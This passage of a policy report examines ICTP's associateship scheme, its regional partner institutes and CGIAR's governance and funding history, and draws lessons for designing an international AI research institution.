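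The value of a return condition depends on what the country lacks. An emigrant in Boston can write papers with a colleague in Bogotá, but can't teach a course or run a laboratory there. A university short of lecturers therefore needs people to come back, while one with enough staff but few outside contacts may gain as much from emigrants who stay in touch. Colombia is a middle-income country with thousands of active researchers for emigrants to work with, so its experience is a poor guide to countries that have very few.

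The Colombian work suggests that repeated visits would serve the ICTP better than a single long stay, since the connections seem to need constant upkeep. Former ICTP students expressed a similar view in the tracer study: 54% chose research collaborations between the ICTP and local institutions as what did most for science in their countries, and 38% chose the return of graduates.

### What an AI version would have to copy

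The home post is the easiest part of the scheme to overlook. A shared AI institute could ask each applicant's university to promise in writing to keep paying the applicant's salary and to release them for the visits. Where there are no such posts, the institute would have to help create them, perhaps by paying part of a new lecturer's salary for the first few years. Otherwise, like the ICTP, it will mostly find candidates in countries that already have a research community.

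An international AI institution should also copy the length of the award and the practice of bringing students, but the visits should probably be closer together. Three trips in six years may suit a mathematician, but AI changes too quickly for two-year gaps. The ICTP already offers more frequent visits through the Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development, which supports up to ten associateships that allow three visits in three years. Regional branches could make shorter trips practical, as the ICTP's partner institute in Brazil may do for its own associates.

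The biggest change would be in what associates need at home. Roederer (2006), in *The House that Abdus Built*, points out that theoretical physics needs no costly infrastructure, so a physicist can continue the work begun in Trieste with little more than a computer and a library. An AI researcher would need compute to do the same, so the associateship should include computing time that the researcher can use at home between visits and share with students there. The ICTP has taken a step in this direction with a consortium created in 2024, which it describes as a way to open scientific computing to more researchers. Even then, the institute would compete with AI companies that offer far more compute and much higher salaries than a university abroad.

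Some associates will still leave, and the Colombian evidence suggests that the institute should keep them involved. It could pay for emigrants to spend a month or two each year teaching and collaborating at a university in their home country. This would be Salam's scheme in reverse, and it would cost little because the emigrants' employers abroad would still pay their salaries.

If the institute is part of a risk agreement, it could suspend visits and computing time when a government breaks its commitments. But this would first hurt scientists who had no say in the matter, and some of them might emigrate as a result.

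## Opening regional branches: ICTP partners in Brazil, Rwanda, China, Mexico and Vietnam

Since 2012 the ICTP has been trying to bring some of its training closer to the scientists it serves. It calls its branches partner institutes and wants each to do for one region what its Trieste headquarters does for the world. In Physics Today's *From Beijing to Kigali, ICTP makes itself at home* (2014), Fernando Quevedo, then the ICTP's director, said people who could not get to Italy would find the branches easier to reach.

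### How a branch is made

The host country's government or science academy signs an agreement with UNESCO to set up a "Category 2" institute, which works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of it. The host country has to keep the institute solvent. The ICTP itself is a Category 1 institute, which is part of UNESCO. The ICTP then signs a separate agreement with a local university that sets out who governs the branch and what each side supplies.

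The order in which a branch opens and gains UNESCO status can vary. São Paulo opened under an agreement with the ICTP and received its UNESCO status later. In Beijing, the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed with UNESCO first, in May 2017, as ICTP reported.

ICTP lends each branch its name, some of its teachers and its way of running courses and visits. As of 2014, it also gave new branches a little start-up money but expected them to raise the rest locally. It could hardly have offered more, since nearly all of its funding comes from Italy.

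Category 2 status expires unless UNESCO renews it. Independent experts evaluate the institute, and then UNESCO's Executive Board decides whether to renew its status. This can be slow. According to the Nigerian Delegation to UNESCO, a Nigerian water centre needed a temporary extension because the experts had not finished their evaluation.

### São Paulo: a strong host

The ICTP South American Institute for Fundamental Research (ICTP-SAIFR) opened in 2012 inside São Paulo State University's Institute of Theoretical Physics, a graduate school that dates from 1952. The branch therefore had physicists, students and a building from the start. It also had a rich local funder, the state research agency FAPESP.

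ICTP-SAIFR's *Acordo de Cooperação* (2024), the agreement its partners renewed in 2023, gives control to a steering committee of four to six people. Seats go to the ICTP's director, the university's rector, the major funders, a Brazilian science body and someone from elsewhere in the region. Decisions need a two-thirds majority, so the ICTP alone can neither impose nor block a decision. A separate council of ten well-known scientists reviews the programme and supervises hiring.

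The institute raises about 5 million reais a year, or roughly $1 million at the exchange rate in the agreement. FAPESP gives 3.5 million of this and private donors about 1 million. The money supports more than 40 fellows, over 25 international events and some 1,200 visitors a year. But FAPESP does not let the institute spend its grant on administration, so the university pays the staff who book flights, arrange visas and write reports to funders. The director and deputy director are professors there and get nothing extra for running the branch.

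Even at ICTP-SAIFR, the host university has been slow to hire the five researchers it promised in 2011. It hired one in 2013, who died in 2019, and another in 2022. The other four posts were still empty when the partners renewed their agreement. The renewed agreement makes hiring depend on the university's annual budget and state employment rules. In 2025 the institute advertised research positions whose holders would be strong candidates for permanent posts in 2026–27.

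The funding is also less secure than it looks. FAPESP's *ICTP South American Institute for Fundamental Research* records a grant that began in November 2025 to keep activities going while the agency reviewed a larger one. Still, everyone who discussed the branch with Perez and colleagues for UNESCO's 2024 evaluation thought it had succeeded. It does good research, organises events for the region and runs its own associateship scheme.

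### Kigali: active but short of staff

The East African Institute for Fundamental Research (ICTP-EAIFR) opened at the University of Rwanda in October 2018. Physics World's *International physics hub opens African outpost* put the Rwandan government's contribution at an estimated $6.5 million over five years, or $1.3 million a year. This is more than the São Paulo institute raises, but that institute's figure excludes the building, administrators and professors' salaries, which its university pays for separately. The Kigali institute probably had to cover much more of this from its own budget. It also opened without money for scholarships.

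Perez and colleagues found that Trieste had helped with teaching and events, but that administrative problems had held the institute back. Its director and several other staff then left. The post stayed empty until 3 November 2025, when Catherine Meriaux, a geophysicist already at the institute, took over, according to ICTP-EAIFR's *New Direction for EAIFR and "No! Fireworks" says the Institute's New Director* (2025). The ICTP has a seat on this branch's steering committee too, along with the university and the education ministry, so a seat does not guarantee good management.

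The institute kept operating during the vacancy. In July 2025 it hosted an international school on statistical physics, which two scientists from Trieste helped organise. It welcomed six new postgraduates that October (ICTP-EAIFR, 2025), compared with 16 students in its first intake. In April 2026 it invited applications for a two-year master's degree modelled on the ICTP's Diploma. The University of Rwanda awards the degree. This is an advantage of having a university as host, because the ICTP cannot award degrees itself. The university's agreement with the ICTP runs until April 2028.

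### Beijing: a host that hardly needs Trieste

ICTP Asia-Pacific belongs to the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its director, Yue-Liang Wu, is a former ICTP associate who helped plan the branch. In 2014 he expected it to train many of the 200 graduate students the university admitted from developing countries each year. Ten years later, Perez and colleagues found that the branch was doing research but not collaborating with the ICTP or with centres in other countries.

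That finding now needs some qualification. In November 2025 the branch co-hosted a two-week training workshop with the ICTP. ICTP-AP's *All News* reports 33 participants from more than ten countries, and the ICTP's director lectured by video link. The branch repeated the workshop in 2026 with students from seven countries but named no co-host. Most of its other recent events were for Chinese students or had only Chinese institutes as co-organisers.

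The branch may be doing well as a physics institute, but it is doing much less for its neighbours than Wu had hoped, probably because a strong national academy gains little from working with Trieste. Money does not seem to be the cause, since Chinese government programmes paid for both workshops. Politics may also deter some neighbours. When the branch was still being planned, Reinabelle Reyes, an ICTP Diploma graduate working in Manila, told *Physics Today* that many Filipinos saw China as a bully. An AI institute that opened a branch in the United States or China would probably face worse versions of both problems.

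### Chiapas: a name with little behind it

The Mesoamerican Centre for Theoretical Physics (MCTP) opened in 2013 at the Autonomous University of Chiapas, in southern Mexico. It held four scientific meetings that year with $200,000 from Mexico's science agency, CONACYT. It also planned a doctoral programme for Central America and the Caribbean, where students could not then take a doctorate in physics or mathematics. The university announced that the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow would chair the centre's scientific council.

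The university then planned to turn the centre into a larger Category 2 institute. But UNACH was still discussing staff, buildings and equipment with CONACYT when it publicised the plan. People at the ICTP told Perez and colleagues that the new institute never reached a significant level of activity.

The original centre, MCTP, still exists. It listed six events between September and November 2026, four of them online, and has offered a seven-month online diploma in physics. This may be useful to students with no good physics department nearby, but it is far less than the founders had planned. The centre still says it grew out of an effort to create a regional headquarters for the ICTP. In late 2026 its home page carried a Russian advertisement for an online casino, so the page was probably not checked often.

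### Vietnam: UNESCO status without the ICTP's name

Vietnam's Academy of Science and Technology runs two Category 2 centres, one for physics and one for mathematics, which it inaugurated in October 2021. Perez and colleagues do not count them among the four partner institutes. The centres have the same UNESCO status as the ICTP's branches, but they are Vietnamese centres that cooperate with the ICTP and do not use its name.

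In 2026 UNESCO's Executive Board extended the status of both centres for eight years, to 2034. index.vn's *UNESCO extends Category II status of two Vietnamese science centers to 2034* reports that independent evaluators had found the centres' legal framework and rules in order. UNESCO and the Vietnamese government still had to sign a new agreement before carrying out the extension.

The mathematics centre has its own agreement with the ICTP. It reported holding 15 international schools, with more than 500 participants, and 13 international conferences between 2020 and 2025. These totals do not separate foreign participants from Vietnamese ones, so they are better evidence of an active national centre than of a regional one.

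Vietnam could also build on a long relationship with the ICTP. The International Centre for Physics' *ICTP and Vietnamese Science* (2024) credits the ICTP with helping more than 1,500 Vietnamese scientists attend its events and courses. A country with an established academy can apparently get much of what a branch offers without hosting one, and the ICTP's reputation does not suffer if the country's own centre later declines.

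### Two successes out of four

ICTP staff told Perez and colleagues that two of the four partnerships had succeeded, presumably those in São Paulo and Kigali. The staff said the results depended largely on the host's capacity and commitment, which the ICTP could not control.

The true success rate may be lower. A fifth branch opened in May 2014 at the Izmir Institute of Technology in Turkey, but ten years later it was no longer among the partner institutes. Including it would make the success rate two out of five.

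The cases mostly support the ICTP staff's attribution of failures to the hosts, though that explanation is also convenient for the staff. The ICTP offered each branch roughly the same things, and the results were very different. The Beijing branch shows that a host needs the desire to serve other countries as well as the capacity. However, the ICTP chose its hosts and could have asked more of them before lending its name.

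### Cheaper ways to work abroad

The ICTP also has two lighter kinds of partnership.

| Form | Number in 2024 | Who runs it | What the ICTP contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner institute | 4 | A host university or academy, usually with a steering committee | Its name, teachers, help with events and sometimes start-up money |
| Affiliated centre | 8 | An existing institute or university department | Money for schools and workshops, and access to the STEP and associateship schemes |
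| Research network | 7 | Scientists in several countries, with one partner as coordinator | Travel money |

The ICTP chooses affiliated centres through an open call, so it can look for departments that already function. Each centre works with one of the ICTP's research sections, whose scientists know the subject and can judge the work. If a partnership goes badly, the ICTP loses only a few summer schools. But an event at an affiliated centre takes more of the ICTP staff's time than one in Trieste, and most sections have only one such centre.

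Research networks cost even less and can be large. The ICTP's network for regional climate research has more than 600 participants. But a network can only connect scientists who already have jobs. To create new posts or train a country's first graduate students, a region needs something more like the institute in Kigali.

Perez and colleagues judged the lighter forms more successful overall, but nobody has compared what each form achieves for its cost. The evaluators recommended that the ICTP make this comparison. They also found that the share of ICTP activities held outside Italy fell from 27% in 2014 to 14% in 2024, which the ICTP blames on a lack of money. So the branches have not led the ICTP to move more of its own work out of Trieste.

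In its response to the evaluation, the ICTP suggested that affiliated centres could later become partner institutes. This approach is sensible because the ICTP would see how a host behaves before giving it a bigger role. It would be harder to follow if branches were part of a risk agreement, because a government that signs might expect a branch in return, even if it has no university that can run one. It would be safer to offer every member a place in the networks and a chance to host an affiliated centre, and to promise branches only to hosts that have already done well.

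### Early signs of trouble and what to settle first

The clearest warning sign is that a host has announced an institute without budgeting for its staff. Chiapas had a Nobel laureate and money for meetings while the university was still working out whom it could employ. A long leadership vacancy is also serious, especially if other staff are leaving, and so is a shrinking student intake. For a wealthy branch like Beijing, more useful measures are how many participants come from neighbouring countries and how often the branch works with its parent. Unfilled research posts are a weaker sign, since São Paulo has done well despite them.

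Neil Turok, who founded a network of mathematics institutes in Africa, warned the ICTP in 2014 that international partners "have to be aware that they are not in charge". The parent institution therefore has most influence before it signs the agreement with the host. It should ask for a budget that covers administrators as well as science, and ask that the first few research posts be filled before the branch opens. The agreement should state who appoints an acting director if the director leaves, and how soon. It should also reserve a share of places for people from other countries and say who will pay for their scholarships. For an AI branch, the agreement would also need to say who pays for computing.

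The parent should also make it easy to withdraw its name from a branch. The São Paulo agreement lasts five years, lapses unless all parties agree to renew it, and lets either side leave with six months' notice. Its clause on names is headed "ICTP and UNESCO", but the English text forbids unauthorised use only of UNESCO's name. A new institution should protect its own name as well, and should require a branch to stop using it when the agreement ends.

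## Paying for and governing a network: CGIAR from 1971 to 2026

CGIAR began in 1971, when a group of donors came together to fund four existing research centres, each with its own board and staff. The ICTP, by contrast, began as one centre and added branches later. Donors and reformers have tried for decades to make the CGIAR centres work more like one organisation, with limited success.

### The design of 1971

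The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the first four centres in the 1960s. One worked on rice in the Philippines, one on maize and wheat in Mexico (CIMMYT), and two on tropical farming, in Nigeria and Colombia. The rice and wheat centres quickly bred short-stemmed varieties with much higher yields. This created demand for more centres than the foundations could afford, so they looked for other donors.

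*CGIAR Reform—Why So Difficult?* (McCalla, 2014) describes the arrangement they reached. Alex McCalla, an agricultural economist, chaired CGIAR's technical committee and later CIMMYT's board, and he says he is not a disinterested observer.

The system had three independent parts. Each centre hired its own scientists and ran its own research, and each donor chose which centres to support. A Technical Advisory Committee of outside experts advised on priorities and reviewed the centres' work. The World Bank provided a secretariat and the chair, always one of its vice-presidents. CGIAR had no legal existence and was simply a yearly meeting of donors and centres. The chair's only formal powers were to set the agenda and declare when the donors had reached consensus.

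The system depended on the World Bank's money. Other donors first chose which centres to fund, and the Bank then filled gaps in the budgets that the technical committee had recommended. If a centre needed $10 million and other donors offered $8 million, the Bank could add the remaining $2 million, so a centre that was unpopular with donors could still carry out its programme. In the early years, over 80% of the centres' money was unrestricted, so they could spend it as they chose, and they faced only one full review every five years.

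McCalla thinks this was a brilliant design because it persuaded aid agencies to pay for long-term research without letting them run it. He argues that scientists need stable institutions, and he knows of no good research organisation that has lasted on project grants alone.

### More centres and less unrestricted money

| Year | Centres | Members | Budget | Unrestricted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
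| 1971 | 4 | 11 | $15 million | Over 80% in the early years |
| 2000 | 16 | 58 | $330 million | 50% |
| 2006 | 15 | 64 | $450 million | 42% |
| 2010 | 15 | 64 | $650 million | 34% |

McCalla's figures imply that unrestricted money rose from about $165 million in 2000 to $220 million in 2010, only slightly faster than inflation. Over the same period, restricted money rose from about $165 million to $430 million. Donors as a group maintained their unrestricted support but tied most of the new money to purposes of their own.

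CGIAR widened its goals partly to raise money. In the late 1980s its chair, hoping to attract environmental funding, proposed inviting ten existing institutes to join, in fields such as forestry, fisheries and water. CGIAR added five centres and had 18 by the early 1990s. European donors had promised new money for forestry research, but it never came.

Two changes in the mid-1990s did more lasting damage. First, the World Bank offered an extra $20 million if other donors gave twice as much in new core money. To reach the target, CGIAR let centres and donors relabel some existing special projects as core funding, although the technical committee had not reviewed them. Second, the Bank stopped filling the gaps other donors left and began to give its money before they did. It complained that it had been supporting the centres nobody else wanted to fund, which is a fair objection to any guarantee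 of this kind. But McCalla argues that after these changes the committee's priorities no longer affected where the money went. CGIAR's research programme came to consist of the work that 18 separate centres could persuade donors to fund.

### Why mergers failed

In 1994 the technical committee prepared options for restructuring, including one that would have reduced the 18 centres to 10. A new chair was about to start a fundraising drive and feared that talk of closures would harm it. The donors agreed to shelve the detailed proposals, and the committee shredded nearly every copy. In 1998 a review proposed making the centres divisions of a single corporation, but the donors rejected the idea.

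CIMMYT and the rice centre discussed a merger between 2003 and 2005. CIMMYT's board was in favour, but the rice centre's board changed members during the talks and refused to accept a shared board. McCalla believes the merger would have led to several others, though he may be too hopeful because he chaired CIMMYT's board at the time and supported the plan.

Donors could stop funding a centre, but they could not order it to merge or close, because each centre was a separate legal body. They also decided by consensus, which let a few donors protect a centre they favoured. Host countries had interests too, and when reviewers recommended in 2003 that a centre in India move its headquarters to Africa, India objected strongly and the donors set up task forces instead. Donors forced one centre, in The Hague, to close in 2004 by cutting its funding, but McCalla thinks the bitterness of the process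 made later closures harder.

Merging two livestock centres in Africa required a strong scientific case and agreement among the donors before they asked the boards to act. Even then, the merger took about four years and was completed in 1994.

### From the Consortium to One CGIAR

When food prices soared in 2007 and 2008, there was talk of doubling CGIAR's budget, and many people thought a more centralised organisation would be more likely to get the money. Under the reform of 2008–2011, the centres formed a Consortium with its own board and chief executive, and the donors formed a Fund. The Fund paid for large joint research programmes under contracts with the Consortium. This moved much of the planning, and the responsibility for results, from the centres to the system level. But the centres still opposed losing their independence, and all 15 kept their boards. McCalla doubted that the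 Consortium could enforce its contracts against them.

The reform may have increased funding for a while. The economist Uma Lele writes in Rural 21's *Moving towards "One CGIAR"* (2021) that funding, including unrestricted funding, rose until about 2014 and then declined. The food crisis could explain the rise just as well.

In 2016 the centres and funders replaced the Consortium with a System Organization, which handles central administration, and a System Council. The current version of the framework they agreed (CGIAR, 2026) gives funders up to 15 of the Council's 20 regular votes. The Council approves the overall budget and the division of unrestricted money. If it has to vote, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and the support of funders who provide two-thirds of the contributions, so a few large donors can block it. The centres secured a written principle that they should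 keep any task they can do more efficiently themselves. The reform settled who controlled the pooled money but took little else from the centres.

One CGIAR, which the Council endorsed in November 2019, was much more ambitious. It put three managing directors in charge of a common management structure. New science groups were to design projects, assign research staff and balance research budgets across the centres, tasks the centres had previously managed themselves. The centres held an emergency assembly that December, and CGIAR (2020) adjusted the details and deadlines in response to their proposals. Three of the 15 centres were still undecided about joining when Lele wrote, and some never signed the integration agreement. They had reason to hesitate, because a centre's board would have remained legally responsible for its staff and grants while managers elsewhere made many of the decisions.

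A compromise followed in November 2023. CGIAR (2023) called it the Integrated Partnership, a federation in which the centres kept their boards and had a General Assembly to represent them. The federation also had a system board, with no members representing the centres. CGIAR's *Update on the implementation of the Integrated Governance Arrangements* (2024) provided for two members of the system board to sit on each centre's board, which gave the system votes in every centre.

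### The centres win a majority

To change this, the centres proposed in November 2025 that the chairs of all their boards join the partnership's board and form a majority of it (CGIAR, *Communiqué from the General Assembly of Centers*, 2025). They said this would strengthen oversight and reduce the cost of dealing with one another. The existing board wanted a more even mix, with only some of the centre chairs.

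Legal and governance staff at CGIAR (2025) set out the case for each model. If the centres' chairs sat on the board, nobody would have to persuade the centres to accept its decisions afterwards. But the chairs would owe a duty both to their own centre and to the whole network, when budget cuts were bound to hurt some centres more than others. The staff estimated that the centres' proposal would eventually save $428,500 a year. This is about 0.2% of the central budget, so cost was a poor reason to choose either model.

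The centres largely got what they wanted. Since 15 June 2026 the board has consisted of the centre chairs and six independent members, one of whom chairs it. The board now appoints its own independent members, and the General Assembly no longer exists. The International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington, one of the centres, arranged for the two members from the old system board to leave its own board on that date (IFPRI 2026).

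The voting rules limit what this majority can do. Under the new charter of CGIAR (2026), a decision without consensus needs three-quarters of all the votes. Each chair has one vote for every centre whose board they lead, so with every seat filled the centres have 15 votes and the independent members have 6:

0.75 × 21 = 15.75, so a decision needs 16 votes

The centres can't pass anything without at least one independent member, and any six votes can block a decision. Six centres that feared a merger could therefore stop the board from recommending it. The actual numbers may differ slightly, because two forestry centres that share a board, now called the Landscape Alliance, had not taken up their seat. In CGIAR's *SC24 Chair's Summary* (2026), the Council urged them to do so.

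The board can withhold pooled money from a centre that breaks the rules. It can also expel one, if two-thirds of the other centres agree. But it can't prevent a centre from raising its own funds or from leaving with a year's notice. These sanctions matter more to centres that get more of their money through the system.

### Windows and bilateral grants

A donor can give to CGIAR in four ways. The first three, which CGIAR calls windows, go through a trust fund that the World Bank administers.

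| Channel | What the donor chooses | Expected for 2026, as of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | The whole research portfolio | $104 million |
| Window 2 | A particular research programme | $92 million |
| Window 3 | A particular centre | About $485 million, together with bilateral grants |
| Bilateral grant | A project, under a contract made directly with a centre | Included above |

The first two figures come from the budget of CGIAR (2025). The third is an estimate from the same budget, which charges 2% on all contributions to help pay for central costs and expected to collect $9.7 million from Window 3 and bilateral grants:

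$9.7 million ÷ 0.02 = $485 million

On these figures, Window 1 provides only about 15% of the funding, and Windows 1 and 2 together provide just under 30%. The board and Council can move Window 1 money between programmes but have little say over most of the rest.

The donors who leave their money unearmarked also pay most of the central costs. In 2026, the System Organization, governing bodies and independent evaluators were expected to cost about $40 million, while the 2% charge would bring in less than $14 million. Nearly $20 million of the difference would come from Window 1. A charge of roughly 5% on every contribution would have covered that amount. As things stand, a donor that wants all its money to go to research has a reason to earmark it.

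The rest of Window 1 first funds the ring-fenced genebank budget and a few common services. CGIAR divides what remains among the research programmes according to the impact it expects each to have by 2040.

### The funding shock of 2025–26

CGIAR expected its programmes to receive $289 million through Windows 1 and 2 in 2025, but they received $219.6 million, about 24% less. The approved budget for 2026 was $176.9 million, and the centres did not receive their first estimates for that year until 18 December 2025.

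The outlook then improved, and by 14 April CGIAR expected $229.1 million for 2026, including $90.2 million that was unearmarked (Milach and Sundstrom, 2026, *2025–30 Science & Innovation Portfolio*). But almost 90% of the increase over the budget came earmarked through Window 2, so it did not go evenly to the programmes that had lost money. Funding for the Sustainable Farming programme was still 26% below its 2025 level, while the small budget for capacity had more than tripled.

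Management used some of the extra Window 1 money to top up programmes whose expected Window 2 contributions had not arrived. The World Bank used to do something close to this as the donor of last resort, but on a much larger scale.

The worst losses were outside these two windows. The United States had long paid for crop breeding at international centres through its aid agency, USAID, but cut that support sharply when it dismantled the agency in 2025. Other donors were also giving less. *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (Alcorn, 2026) reports that CIMMYT lost about 40% of its budget, or $80 million, and that its leaders feared it might not survive another year without new funding. CIMMYT's loss alone exceeded the whole network's shortfall in Windows 1 and 2. China was interested in filling part of the gap, but on conditions that could have restricted access to CIMMYT's seed collection.

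If donors had given that $80 million to the whole network and CGIAR had spread the loss evenly, the loss would have been about 8% of a combined budget of roughly $1 billion. Pooling can't replace a donor that leaves, but it can keep one centre from bearing most of the loss. CIMMYT was still highly vulnerable in a network with dozens of funders, so having many donors is not enough if each ties its money to particular centres. An AI institution with several sites would face the same risk.

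### Autonomy or central control

The best argument for central control is that independent centres don't divide the work sensibly. By the 1980s three of them were competing over rice in Africa, and small national research services complained that one centre after another demanded their attention. Most of the centres' mandates date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and problems such as climate change don't fit them. Someone must be able to close an outdated programme or move its money, and a board made up mostly of centre chairs is badly placed to do that.

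The best argument for autonomy is that CGIAR's most famous work came from centres with a clear task, steady money and very little supervision. The Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), written with the Food Security Leadership Council, adds that decades of reorganisation have cost millions of dollars and done little for collaboration. It calls the present structure "top-heavy" and recommends reducing the central office to a small team spread across the centres. It also asks donors to give at least 75% of their regular contributions as general support, either to CGIAR or to a centre. Both organisations have long supported the centres, and they give little evidence of what the central office achieves with its funding.

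Central costs take up 18% of the budget for Windows 1 and 2, but only about 6% of all the money going to CGIAR and its centres. These costs include $9.3 million for independent scientific advice and evaluation, which donors would probably want under any structure. In 2025 the central bodies spent 24% less than planned, the same proportion that the programmes lost.

McCalla wanted fewer centres and the Crawford Fund wants freer ones, but they agree that CGIAR has repeatedly added layers at the top without changing the structure below. This seems right, because the reforms since 2008 gave the system more committees and responsibility, but not control over most of the money or the legal power to reorganise the centres. The reforms did not solve the earmarking problem either. Unrestricted money was 34% of the total in 2010, and Window 1 is now about 15%. The two categories may not match exactly,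 but a difference this large suggests that centralisation did not win donors' trust.

A new AI institution could decide how to divide authority between its central body and its sites before the sites exist. The sites could choose their own research and hire their own staff, while the central body owns the shared computing and sets the rules on security and audits. If the institution is part of a risk agreement, those rules should bind every site, and no group of sites should be able to block them. CGIAR's centres can leave with their laboratories and grants, but if an AI site could leave with a dangerous model, the agreement would be very hard to enforce.

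The founders should also give each site a fixed term, so that closing one means declining to renew it. They should charge earmarked grants their full share of the common costs from the first year, before donors get used to paying less.

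## Working with national research systems: what CGIAR built in partner countries

CGIAR's centres employed only about 3% of the developing world's maize researchers and 4% of its wheat researchers, according to *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001). Most of the others worked in national research systems, meaning a country's public research bodies, universities, and the extension services that advise farmers. The centres' results therefore depended heavily on what these systems could do with the plants and training they received.

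### How a rice variety reaches a farmer

Rice in India shows how the centres and national systems divided the work. Breeders cross two plants by fertilising one with pollen from the other, then grow the offspring and select the best over several generations. In the mid-1960s, the rice centre in the Philippines used this method to breed IR8, the first major short-stemmed rice variety of the Green Revolution.

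The centres supplied national breeders with germplasm, meaning seed or other plant material used to breed new varieties. Indian breeders tested the short-stemmed rice in local conditions and crossed it with plants that resisted local diseases and pests. The government then released the best of the new varieties, meaning it approved them for farmers to grow. A government could also release a centre's variety unchanged. Either way, a new variety usually took ten years or more.

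The local work made a large difference. A study of India from Evenson and Gollin's project concluded that the first short-stemmed varieties would have suited only about 35% of the country's irrigated and rain-fed rice land. Later generations, with the added resistance, raised the share to more than 80%.

In Sub-Saharan Africa in the 1960s and 1970s, national and international programmes tried to skip breeding for local conditions by introducing varieties from Asia and Latin America. Governments released many of these varieties, but farmers planted few of them except wheat. Suitable varieties arrived only in the 1980s, after breeders had started from plants adapted to Africa. Similarly, in the United States, farmers in Alabama had got useful hybrid maize about 20 years after farmers in Iowa, because nobody had yet bred it for Alabama.

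### Who bred the varieties

Evenson and Gollin counted more than 8,000 releases of modern varieties in 11 food crops between 1965 and 1998. These came from over 400 breeding programmes in more than 100 countries.

| Origin of the variety | Share of releases |
|---|---|
| An international centre made the cross | 36% |
| A national programme made the cross, using a parent or earlier ancestor from a centre | 22% |
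| No cross by a centre in its ancestry (nearly all from national programmes) | About 42% |

Private firms bred less than 5% of all the varieties, and research organisations in rich countries contributed very little directly.

The 36% figure counts some varieties more than once, because several countries often released the same one. Evenson and Gollin estimate that there were about 6,000 distinct varieties and that the centres made the crosses for 20–25% of them. That is still a large share for so few scientists, but national programmes made most of the crosses, a fact that popular accounts of the Green Revolution tend to leave out.

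A count of releases gives a variety that nobody planted the same weight as one that covered a million hectares. For rice and several other crop groups, the centres' varieties made up a larger share of farmland than of releases, so the count probably understates their importance. However, CGIAR commissioned the study, and analysts at its centres supplied much of the data. The economic value of the varieties, and how much of it CGIAR can claim, is harder to determine.

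The centres' contribution was largest in the Middle East, North Africa and Sub-Saharan Africa, where national breeding was generally weak. A large contribution from the centres can therefore mean that a country had few breeders of its own. An AI institute that counted the countries using its models would have the same problem, since those using them unchanged might be the ones with the least scientific capacity.

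### What the training achieved

The centres also trained the people who would use their material. *Evaluation and Impact of Training in the CGIAR* (Stern, de Vaccaro and Lynam, 2006) cites records of about 90,000 participants in group events between 1990 and 2004, and about 13,000 people who trained individually. The centres spent about $380 million on training over those 15 years.

The larger figure is a poor guide to how many scientists the centres trained, because some centres included conferences, field days and study tours. One event on tree nurseries and HIV/AIDS accounted for 555 participants. In 2003 the World Bank used the number of trainee days to help decide a small part of its grant to CGIAR, which may have encouraged centres to count more of these events.

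The individual training was more substantial. At the five centres with fairly complete records, the proportion of individual trainees studying for a degree rose from about 40% in 1990 to 60% in 2003. But degree students were spending less time at the centres. The share who stayed for more than two years fell from 52% in 1990–92 to 36% in 1999–2004. Earmarked funding made long training harder to arrange, because a project that lasts two or three years can't easily pay for a whole doctorate. Group courses also became shorter.

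Most of the former trainees who replied were pleased with their training, and 91% of course participants who answered the question were satisfied with the content. But only 359 of the 2,850 people on the mailing list replied, and the evaluators expected that less satisfied trainees were less likely to have done so. The best predictor of dissatisfaction was difficulty in using the new skills back home, which a better course could not have fixed.

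Stern and colleagues also visited seven countries, where they found that many leaders of national agricultural research had trained at the centres. They could not measure what the training had done for farmers or the poor. CGIAR's Science Council, commenting on the evaluation, noted that many trainees left their institutes after returning home. It suspected that much of the benefit had gone to the trainees themselves, through better pay and promotion. A breeder who moves from a public institute to a local seed company may still be useful to the country, but the institute has to train someone else.

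### ISNAR, the service for national systems

An institute with good breeders can still fail if it can't set priorities or manage a budget. CGIAR set up the International Service for National Agricultural Research (ISNAR) in 1979 to help with such problems. ISNAR, the centre in The Hague that donors later forced to close, advised national institutes, wrote guides to planning and project management, and trained research managers.

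ISNAR had never settled whether it was a research centre or an advisory service. CGIAR's money was supposed to pay for knowledge that any country could use. A new method for setting research priorities would qualify, but helping one government reorganise its institute was harder to justify, even though weak systems needed this kind of help. In 2002 an external review concluded that ISNAR could not continue as a separate centre.

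CGIAR's *Restructuring ISNAR* (2003) rejected a sharp division between research and services. But it found that many others could by then advise on management, including the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, private consultants, and the large national systems of Brazil and India. It recommended that a smaller successor to ISNAR devote 70–80% of its effort to studying how research institutions change, and leave most advisory work to others.

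ISNAR's successor opened in Addis Ababa in April 2004 as a division of IFPRI, CGIAR's food policy centre. It started with few of ISNAR's staff. According to Heidhues and Mule's *Report of the Center-Commissioned External Review* (2007), IFPRI invited seven of ISNAR's international staff to apply for the new posts and rejected six. The division's unrestricted funding fell from $3.8 million in 2005 to an expected $2.1 million in 2007. Its users, especially in English-speaking Africa, greatly valued its training and advice, but the reviewers told it to shift towards research.

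Two IFPRI directors argue in IFPRI's *Agrifood science in transition* (2025) that CGIAR perhaps gave up ISNAR's mandate too soon. They point out that many national systems are short of money and struggling to keep talented staff, and they would like something similar to ISNAR to return. Their own institute inherited ISNAR's work, so it might benefit from a revival. It is also unclear how much ISNAR could have done about the underlying problem, since better management can't make up for a government that doesn't pay its researchers, and many African systems were still weak after more than 20 years of ISNAR's advice.

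### The capacity budget in 2025 and 2026

CGIAR's central portfolio now includes a programme called Capacity Sharing. According to Milach and Sundstrom, it received $2.2 million of the portfolio's $219.6 million in 2025, or 1%. In April 2026, CGIAR expected the programme to receive $7.05 million of $229.1 million that year, or 3%.

This increase came entirely from donors who earmarked money for the programme. The unearmarked money that CGIAR assigned to it fell from $1.49 million to $0.12 million, about 0.1% of the portfolio's unearmarked money. The programme could therefore shrink again if a few donors lose interest.

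These sums leave out most of what CGIAR spends on training. Other programmes train people during their research, and the centres have their own grants outside this budget. In the early 2000s the centres' scientists estimated that they spent about a quarter of their time on training, much of it informal. But people trained on a breeding project mostly learn what the project needs. Such a project is less likely to help a national institute recruit staff or plan its next ten years, so that help needs separate funding.

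### Why some national systems grew strong

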